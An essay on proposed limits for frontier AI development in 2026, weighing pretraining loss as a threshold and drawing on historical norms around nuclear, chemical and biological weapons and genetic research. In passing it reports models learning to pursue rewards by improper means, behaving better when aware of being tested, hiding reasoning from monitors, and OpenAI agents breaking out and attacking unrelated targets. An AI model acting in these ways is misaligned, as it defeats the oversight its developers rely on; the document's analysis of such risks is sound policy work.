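If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50, 40 and 25 percent, its loss would be (0.69 + 0.92 + 1.39)/3, or about 1.00. Better predictions lower the loss. Reversing the formula turns each loss into a typical probability, more precisely the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens. OpenAI's figures then look like this:

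| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki doesn't know what new capabilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He also expects models to get better at recognizing tests and current methods of checking their behaviour to work less well. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had achieved a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs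 of trouble in a model's written reasoning.

Loss has several properties of a good focal limit. It is one number, and it doesn't level off as quickly as ordinary test scores do. A developer also knows it before reinforcement learning begins, so an evaluator inside the company could detect a breach months before a release. Ajeya Cotra of METR described loss as a natural measure for many kinds of limit.

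But Pachocki, who proposed the scale, named neither a first limit nor a date for it to take effect, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). One conspicuous candidate for the limit is a perplexity of exactly 2. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so this corresponds to a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, which is inside Pachocki's range. At that loss, the model's typical probability for the correct token is one half. Developers might find a perplexity of 2 easy to agree on, but nothing suggests that danger begins there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

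Developers may not have long to choose a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 in November to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four, compared with about 17 and 28 months at the older rate.

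The exact size of the acceleration is uncertain because OpenAI published figures for only 13 models. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly due to how it was measured. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, and newer models may have had more training on code. Mowshowitz doubts that such a problem explains the curve, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges it has little test data.

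### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss excellent for research and forecasting but thinks it has three drawbacks as a limit.

It misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

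| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, a more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in capability, scoring 130, 132.9 and 140.5, though all three had a loss of about 0.279. A low loss therefore suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

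The result doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the public version of the index ranks the four OpenAI models in the same order, with scores of about 128 for the first GPT-4o, 137 for GPT-4.5, 142 for o1 and 147 for o3. (The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic added many internal tests.) Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that time, OpenAI's best score on the public index rose from about 126 to 152.

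Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap on loss could slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on the public index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. On these figures, a cap would leave progress at about 52 percent of its previous speed, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov notes that halving the speed might still be worthwhile, and perhaps even the right amount. But developers under a cap would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, so the actual slowdown could be smaller.

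Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily raise their measured loss. They could change how training ends, train partly towards a different goal, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. These changes need not make the finished product worse, and customers don't pay for a low loss. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise. By contrast, to lower its score on a capability index, a developer would have to weaken its product or lie about it, and auditors could catch the lie more easily.

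In reply to Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that loss is unusually easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim answered that it is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, although a developer could easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset. An evaluator could reduce that risk by keeping the test data secret. Both agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would be inadequate.

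The third objection is that a cap on loss could make AI more dangerous, because developers might use much more reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a flaw in how one rewards success can teach a model to pursue high scores by improper means. Kaplan thinks larger pretrained models learn good behaviour more reliably, and gives results for four models that had similar later training. The results come from automated checks for misbehaviour, and lower scores are better.

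| Model, from smallest to largest | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This evidence is limited because it comes from four models of one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. On the other side, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan replies that monitors can improve as models do, and judges that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped would be the greater risk. The two men therefore disagree partly about which stage of training is more dangerous, and a limit can hardly track the danger until developers settle that question.

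### Why the two companies' figures can't be compared

Faisal reports Kaplan's explanation that Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own data and units to measure loss, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 therefore don't show that Fable predicts text three times as well. If Pachocki's limit of 0.70 applied directly to Anthropic's figures, even Claude 1 would have broken it in 2023, with a loss of 0.313.

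Part of the difference comes from how models divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 100 for both. If one divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their losses are 100/125 = 0.80 and 100/160 = 0.625. A limit of 0.70 would allow the first model and forbid the second. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any common limit. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that this was easy to correct. One way is to divide by the number of characters instead of tokens.

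The data are harder to equalize. Source code and ordinary prose differ in how predictable they are, and Patel and Han considered loss on a fixed dataset unsuitable for comparing models trained on different data. Neither company is likely to give its private code to a rival, and some models may have been trained on public text. A trusted outsider could test every model on the same secret collection, but developers might still disagree about what it should contain, because including more code would probably make some of them look more advanced.

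A percentage limit would avoid the problem of units if each company kept measuring loss the same way. The baselines could be GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both appeared in mid-2024. By November 2026, OpenAI's lowest loss was about 19 percent below GPT-4o's, and Anthropic's was about 19 percent below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The companies could agree not to go more than 25 percent below the baseline losses, which would mean a limit of about 0.68 for OpenAI and 0.21 for Anthropic. A quarter is a conspicuous fraction, and the rule would appear to treat both companies alike. But equal percentage reductions on different data may not represent equal progress, and a newcomer would have no 2024 model to measure from.

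### What the exchange settled and left open

Within two weeks, two leading rivals had published figures that companies normally keep secret, although Pachocki acknowledged that doing so helps competitors. Each can now see that the other's progress in pretraining accelerated in 2026, and how far releases lag behind internal work. In August, Anthropic already had a model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's. A rival that watched only releases would not have learned of that level of pretraining until Fable 5.2 came out in the autumn.

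Pachocki and Kaplan both consider loss useful, but neither proposes relying on it alone. Pachocki's original proposal included "other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people remain. He also supports having evaluators inside companies and a waiting period before a company uses a new model for capabilities research.

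Kaplan's combination would track the danger better than loss does, but rivals would have many more details to settle. The capability index also has no natural stopping point. A limit of 180 would already be too late for Anthropic, whose unreleased November model scored 186.3. A limit of 200 would allow a further rise almost as large as the 16-point gain from Fable 5 in June to that model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

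The companies have not agreed on a first limit, a common test or who would run it. By 5 December, Google had not published comparable figures, so at least one major rival's position remained unknown. The companies also have not agreed on what would allow a developer to go beyond a limit. Pachocki's milestone is a successor to today's monitors, but he does not specify how well it would have to work. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that research during a pause would continue to produce better training methods. If so, developers would face more pressure to accept a weak successor the longer the limit held, because each would know how much more capable its next model could be.

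## What do earlier norms on weapons and research show?

Rivals have held back from powerful technologies before, in some cases for decades and in others only until someone saw a reason to stop holding back. Five cases can be compared by asking what the limit was, why it stood out, who could see a breach, what a breach would have gained, and whether restraint lasted without enforcement. Restraint doesn't prove that a norm caused it. A government may leave a weapon unused because it fears retaliation or legal penalties, or because the weapon isn't very useful.

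### Nuclear weapons since 1945

The American attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still the only use of nuclear weapons when Chatham House's *Eighty years on from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the world should not forget* (2025) marked their anniversary. *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* (Chyba, 2025) reported in November 2025, with Russia's full-scale invasion in its fourth year, that nuclear weapons had not been used in Ukraine either. Few people had expected them to go unused for so long. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called thermonuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals, and that nobody seemed to find this extravagant.

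The limit covers every nuclear weapon, however small. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners saw no reason to treat the two differently. Others replied that there would be no natural place to stop after the first nuclear explosion. A limit of "none" usually has an advantage over "some" for this reason. Opponents of the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation and does less damage to buildings, objected that armies would be tempted to use it, which would blur the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Schelling saw American arms-control experts dismiss without argument even a plan to generate electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs underground.

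A nuclear attack would also be obvious to everyone at once, so no state could hope to gain from a secret breach.

Fear of retaliation is the main rival explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons. Schelling accepts it for the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which could attack the other without risking destruction. But he also lists wars in which a nuclear power did not use its nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none, including the American wars in Korea and Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, point out that the United States used no nuclear weapons in the crises of its first ten years as a nuclear power, when it had a virtual monopoly. They attribute this restraint partly to the norm, but also to shortages of bombs, doubts about their effectiveness, allied opinion and luck.

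American leaders did not at first want a norm against using nuclear weapons. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the distinction between nuclear and other weapons false and wanted to break it down. That year, President Eisenhower approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons as no less available than other munitions. Yet by 1964, President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used one. Schelling interprets those years as an investment that any country using a nuclear weapon would throw away. He thinks nobody can know whether the tradition could have recovered from a single use in Korea or Vietnam.

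The Soviet Union took part without admitting it. In the 1960s, its official position was that a war in Europe could not stay non-nuclear, but it spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs. Those aircraft would have been useless in a war bound to become nuclear. Schelling regards the conventional build-up on both sides as arms control, as real as a treaty. The build-up was also more convincing than a promise because it cost so much.

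Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traces the origins of the nuclear taboo, which she defines as a de facto prohibition on first use. In her account, the taboo consists of people's beliefs about using the weapons rather than the record of non-use. An antinuclear movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons promoted it for years against the resistance of the American government. The stalemate between the superpowers contributed only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had emerged. She objects to treating the line between nuclear and conventional weapons as a natural focal point, because people had to create it and then defend it whenever someone designed a smaller bomb. If she is right, outsiders can help establish a limit that the most powerful players don't want.

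### How strong is the nuclear taboo?

Surveys suggest that the American public is less attached to the norm against using nuclear weapons than its long record implies. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) found only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and support rose dramatically when they were better than conventional weapons at destroying an important target. Opponents seemed to fear mainly that using them would set a precedent for other states to follow against the United States or its allies, which suggests that they saw non-use more as a useful convention than as a taboo.

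By 2015, far fewer Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan than in 1945, but many would still support a similar decision. In a 2015 poll, 46 percent thought the bombing had been right, down from 85 percent in August 1945. In a separate survey that year, Sagan and Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary war with Iran in which the president faced a choice like Truman's. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), 60 percent would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers.

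Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, varied the numbers in this scenario with 2,957 American adults. Each person chose between continuing a ground war that the United States was expected to win and ending it with a nuclear strike. Support for a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians was 13.8 percent when the scenario left out American deaths and 50 percent when it included 40,000 expected American deaths. For a strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. With only 100 soldiers at risk, more than a fifth of people still preferred a nuclear strike.

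In survey experiments described in Lawfare, Americans and Indians didn't object more to nuclear use by another country than by their own. Between 37 and 54 percent supported it even when a foreign country was responsible, though none of the targets had nuclear weapons.

These answers suggest that the prohibition is not absolute, since an absolute one would not weaken as the number of soldiers at risk grew. They are weaker evidence of what a president would do, because the respondents had no allies or advisers to consider and would not be the person who ended eight decades of restraint. Still, a norm that people abandon once the stakes are high enough may have survived partly because the stakes have rarely been that high. Polls showing support for slower AI development could mislead in the same way if respondents aren't asked what they would accept once a rival was pulling ahead.

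### Poison gas

Armies used gas on a large scale in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war, but it set no penalties, and many of the states that joined reserved the right to use gas if it was used against them. Germany, Britain and the United States had large stocks of gas during the Second World War, but none of them used it on the battlefield. Soldiers could usually recognize a gas attack, although governments could deny responsibility.

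Price and Tannenwald report that historians broadly agree on three reasons for this restraint. Each side threatened to retaliate in kind, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. These reasons overlap, since armies were unprepared partly because moral and legal opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. It also needs explaining why fear of retaliation deterred governments from using gas but not from incendiary bombing, which invited equally terrible retaliation.

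Deterrence can't explain why the United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands. Price and Tannenwald say gas would have been enormously effective there and that there was no threat of retaliation in kind. They also don't accept that armies gave up gas because it was useless. Commanders complained about wind and logistics, but military establishments often judged gas favourably.

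The norm gave much less protection to weaker opponents. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and the Syrian government used it against its own people in the 2010s. None of the victims could reply with gas on a similar scale. Syria kept using gas after joining the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors.

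These breaches did not lead to a widespread return to gas weapons. Most governments had little to gain from using gas, and an attack in Syria did not make it more useful to France or Brazil. AI developers are in a different position, because one that breaks a norm can take customers and staff from all the others.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody knew whether such work was dangerous, so the scientists named the experiments instead of trying to set an acceptable level of risk.

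The pause lasted about seven months, and no breach is known. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments with greater possible danger. The group still advised against the most hazardous experiments.

Until Asilomar, restraint depended mostly on reputation. Few laboratories had the technique, their members knew one another, and several of the people asking for the pause were giving up their own experiments. A scientist who broke the pause would have gained a head start on a discovery, but could hardly have claimed credit for it without publishing the evidence. The pause was also easier to keep because it was temporary and there was no biotechnology industry yet. Genentech, the first major biotechnology company, was founded in 1976.

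Funders then took over much of the enforcement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 and could withdraw money from institutions that ignored them. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene admitted using a carrier molecule before NIH had certified it. The researcher Martin Cline lost grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. NIH could not impose its guidelines on privately funded companies, but they generally followed them, partly to avoid legislation.

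The case therefore shows that a small group of rivals can stop voluntarily before any accident happens. It is weak evidence that they could maintain a voluntary halt for years, and the rules that followed had a funder's backing.

### Heritable genome editing

Scientists drew a similar line after the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier to alter human embryos. At an international summit in December 2015, the organizers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Laboratory research could continue. Pregnancy was a clear place to stop because the changes could then pass to later generations.

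In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A small team had done the work with ordinary laboratory and fertility-clinic equipment. Several foreign scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, and some had advised him against it, but none spoke out publicly. He seems to have expected the work to make him famous, but scientists around the world condemned it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such experiments an explicit crime.

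A single scientist could break the norm because he needed neither a large budget nor many collaborators. One person is less able to do that at the frontier of AI, where training a model takes huge amounts of hardware. It is more worrying that the people who knew stayed silent, since a norm that relies on colleagues to report breaches fails if each leaves the reporting to someone else.

No wave of imitators followed He Jiankui, but the norm may not be the reason. Dozens of countries ban heritable genome editing, his prison sentence was a warning to others, and editing can still cause unintended damage to an embryo. There has also been little demand, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead of editing them.

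### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons altogether, a limit as simple as any in these cases. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, yet it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

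The Biological Weapons Convention set up no inspectorate, and the same fermenters can produce vaccines or weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the facility, but foreign governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

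Because a violation could go undetected for well over a decade, the Soviet government had little reason to fear a response. It could also acquire a weapon that its rival had given up. The United States had ended its own offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little need of biological ones. It may therefore have complied as much because the weapons had low military value as because of the treaty.

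Secrecy also affected what the Soviet scientists believed. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too, and that he changed his mind only after visiting American sites in 1991. Inspections would have helped by exposing the Soviet breach and by showing the Soviet side that the Americans were complying.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

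| Limit | Who could see a breach | Gain from a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of nuclear weapons in war | Everyone, at once | A possible advantage in battle | Has held since 1945, with help from deterrence |
| No use of gas in war | Victims, though attackers could deny it | Sometimes large against unprotected people | Held between the main powers in Europe in the Second World War, but not for weaker opponents |
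| A pause on named DNA experiments | Colleagues and readers of journals | A head start on a discovery | Held for seven months, then funders enforced new rules |
| No pregnancies from edited embryos | Very few people before a birth | Fame and possible customers | One scientist is known to have broken it, and went to prison |
| No biological weapons at all | Almost nobody outside the programme | A weapon that a rival had given up | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |

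The visibility of violations best distinguishes the norms that held from those that failed. The gas attacks are an exception, since some governments used gas even though the world could find out. Five well-known cases can't establish a general rule, and they leave out restraint that never attracted attention.

Some people who want AI developers to hold back take encouragement from Schelling's lecture. They say claims that nobody can stop the AI race resemble earlier claims that nuclear war was inevitable. Like nuclear weapons, frontier AI is expensive, so only a few organizations can build it, and these depend on shareholders, voters or regulators who might object. The public is also already suspicious of AI. But AI lacks a bright line that outsiders can ask about without being experts, though model size is one candidate.

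The argument is right that a prediction of disaster based on game theory can fail, but the nuclear norm restricts something much narrower than AI development. While the norm was taking hold, the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads and kept improving them. As Schelling says, they used these weapons for influence. States could therefore get much of the benefit of their arsenals without breaking the norm. A limit on AI capabilities would be closer to a ban on building better bombs. The superpowers did accept some limits of that kind, but they relied on treaties and monitoring for them.

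Progress in AI is also gradual, so it has no natural line as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. A model slightly more capable than the last one is an ordinary product. A limit on model size is a poor substitute for such a line, because developers keep getting more capability from less computing power.

AI also differs from these earlier cases because companies can profit from it. Armies did not make money by using gas, and the scientists who paused in 1974 had no investors expecting a return. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, observe that outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most important decisions about AI, largely out of public view. Competition rewards these companies for secrecy and speed, and governments often lack the expertise, computing power and legal authority to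 check their work. In these respects, a hidden research project inside an AI company looks more like the Soviet programme than a nuclear attack.

AI developers have some advantages over the Soviet Union's rivals. Their employees change jobs, talk to journalists and sometimes resign in protest, and outside evaluators could work inside the companies. The scientists of 1974 may be the closest precedent because they were a small community of rivals who could judge one another's work. Like those scientists, developers could name particular activities, pause them temporarily and use the pause to write rules for what comes next. They would probably also need a substitute for NIH's control of funding.

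### Do lasting agreements follow disasters?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that AI companies and governments will agree on serious limits before something goes badly wrong. They argue that durable international rules have rarely come from foresight alone. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. After the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks, governments strengthened their national cyber authorities.

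A visible disaster can weaken opposition by making the harm of doing nothing obvious to everyone at once. But Wilkinson and colleagues stress that not every crisis leads to new rules, that the opportunity soon passes, and that the resulting rules may be bad. Countries responded to COVID-19 in a disjointed way. Responses work best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist.

The five cases give this argument mixed support. The ban on gas followed the First World War, the nuclear taboo followed Hiroshima, and China tightened its law after the edited babies. But the recombinant DNA pause came before anyone had been harmed, and the deadly accident at Sverdlovsk did not lead to inspections because the Soviet government hid the cause. A disaster can change shared expectations only if people learn what happened and broadly agree on why. An AI company might be able to conceal an internal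 failure or blame it on a customer.

Wilkinson and colleagues chose three crises to study in detail, so their work can show how a crisis leads to reform but not how often one does. The reforms they describe mostly depended on governments and regulators, so they provide little evidence about norms that companies might sustain alone.

They want governments to prepare before a disaster by drafting treaties that include agreed red lines, giving AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis, and setting up communication channels between rivals. In a crisis, a limit that developers had already discussed and knew how to check would be an obvious choice. Without such a limit, a frightened government might respond to an accident by speeding up its own programme, especially if it blamed a rival. If the first unmistakable warning were a catastrophe on the scale some developers fear, there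 might be no chance to apply the lesson.

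## Have norms among AI developers held so far?

AI companies have promised various forms of restraint since 2018, and they have mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice. In 2023, Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, apparently without ever having paused because of it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed some of their work anyway, and both described the sacrifice as substantial.

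### Promises before 2025

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects are safety-conscious and how close they are, and it has kept competing with all its rivals.

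In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November. By then, two recent graduates had released a copy of similar size. OpenAI was not yet selling such models, so it lost little by waiting.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. These frameworks list the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will need if it finds them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks too, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below a set level. Each company could choose its own level, so rivals could learn little from the promise about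 when a company would stop. Even so, some companies missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

By 2025, the three companies with the oldest frameworks had all made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, considers Anthropic's clause a relaxation of its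 commitments, although the clause is conditional and public, as a good coordination mechanism should be.

A conditional promise can support a norm, because a company has less to gain by cutting its safeguards first if it knows its rivals will then cut theirs. With several companies, however, one careless developer lets all the others relax their safeguards at the same time. A company under commercial pressure also has some freedom to decide that a rival's safeguards aren't comparable.

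These clauses don't specify how rivals should respond together when safeguards fail. Mengesha found that the frameworks focus on preventing accidents and have clear internal triggers for stricter safeguards, but include almost no shared plans for responding to an accident. They also treat each type of danger separately, so a model that copied itself out of a company's computers but couldn't improve itself might not fit any company's categories. In a crisis, the companies would be discussing such a case for the first time, without knowing how the others were likely to reason.

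Mengesha blames incentives for this gap. A company that prepares for a crisis pays the full cost while everyone shares the benefit, and vague plans leave it freer to bargain with regulators and competitors. The nuclear industry has a standard scale for classifying incidents, so nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency. Mengesha proposes a similar tool for AI, a registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file in advance how they would respond to set scenarios. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act.

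The paper's argument is based on reading the policies, and nobody has tested the registry. The paper also appears to describe Anthropic's framework as it stood before February 2026, since it says the companies have made firm commitments to halt.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally assigned its models to AI Safety Levels with increasingly strict safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

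Anthropic first changed the policy in smaller ways. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, it decided that the security standard for level 3 need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level.

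Anthropic gave reasons for each change, arguing, for instance, that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to trick a public model than to steal a copy. It also introduced the level 3 safeguards, which took real work, and has promised to maintain them. But a rival or a regulator could reasonably have wondered whether Anthropic had changed the standard because the model was nearly ready.

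Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the pause commitment itself. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

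Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would become too burdensome, much as players in a repeated game can stop cooperating early because they foresee its end.

The change was narrower than some headlines implied. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. The company moved some future safeguards, such as security strong enough to resist most attacks by leading states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as public but not binding.

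People disagree about whether the old policy was binding. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally. Another replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly called the policy a binding commitment more than a dozen times. If people who followed the company this closely misunderstood its promise, rivals could easily have misunderstood it too.

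### What Anthropic now promises its rivals

The current policy has three commitments that depend on competitors. They refer to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic would have to know | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
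| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying as needed |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these commitments covers a close race in which at least one rival's precautions are weak or unknown, which is when a norm is most needed. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies. In the developers' stag hunt, 57 percent confidence that all the others would hold back was enough to make restraint worthwhile. "Strong evidence" about every competitor is presumably a higher standard.

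Since April 2026, the policy has stated that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and the current version says the company would "strongly consider" doing so. If Anthropic wants to justify going ahead mainly because rivals are creating the same risks anyway, it needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. It must then explain publicly how its rivals affected its reasoning, which makes the policy harder to relax quietly.

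### The autumn of 2026

Developers took several steps towards restraint between September and early December 2026. Some were declarations and others changed what a company did.

| Step | Visible to rivals? | Costly? | Matched? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company heads endorse a slower pace (12 September) | Yes | No | Yes, in words | Nothing definite to keep |
| Anthropic promises to admit embedded evaluators (12 September) | Yes | Somewhat, in secrecy | OpenAI promised to | Evaluators had started by November |
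| OpenAI pauses some training and testing (September) | Through OpenAI's own account | Yes, according to OpenAI | Apparently not | It made no promise about length |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Yes | Not by itself | Depends on each company | Too early to tell |
| Paris Call (9 November) | Yes | Little | By ten companies, but not Google or Meta | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (30 November) | Through Anthropic's own account | Yes, though how much is disputed | OpenAI made a proposal that day instead | Due to last until January |
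| OpenAI calls for agreed limits (30 November) | Yes | No | Anthropic offered to work on measures | No limit to keep yet |

The sequence began when Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The OpenAI agents that broke out in July had also attacked targets unrelated to their task, and he feared that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted every frontier company to admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies to agree on standards and limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included China.

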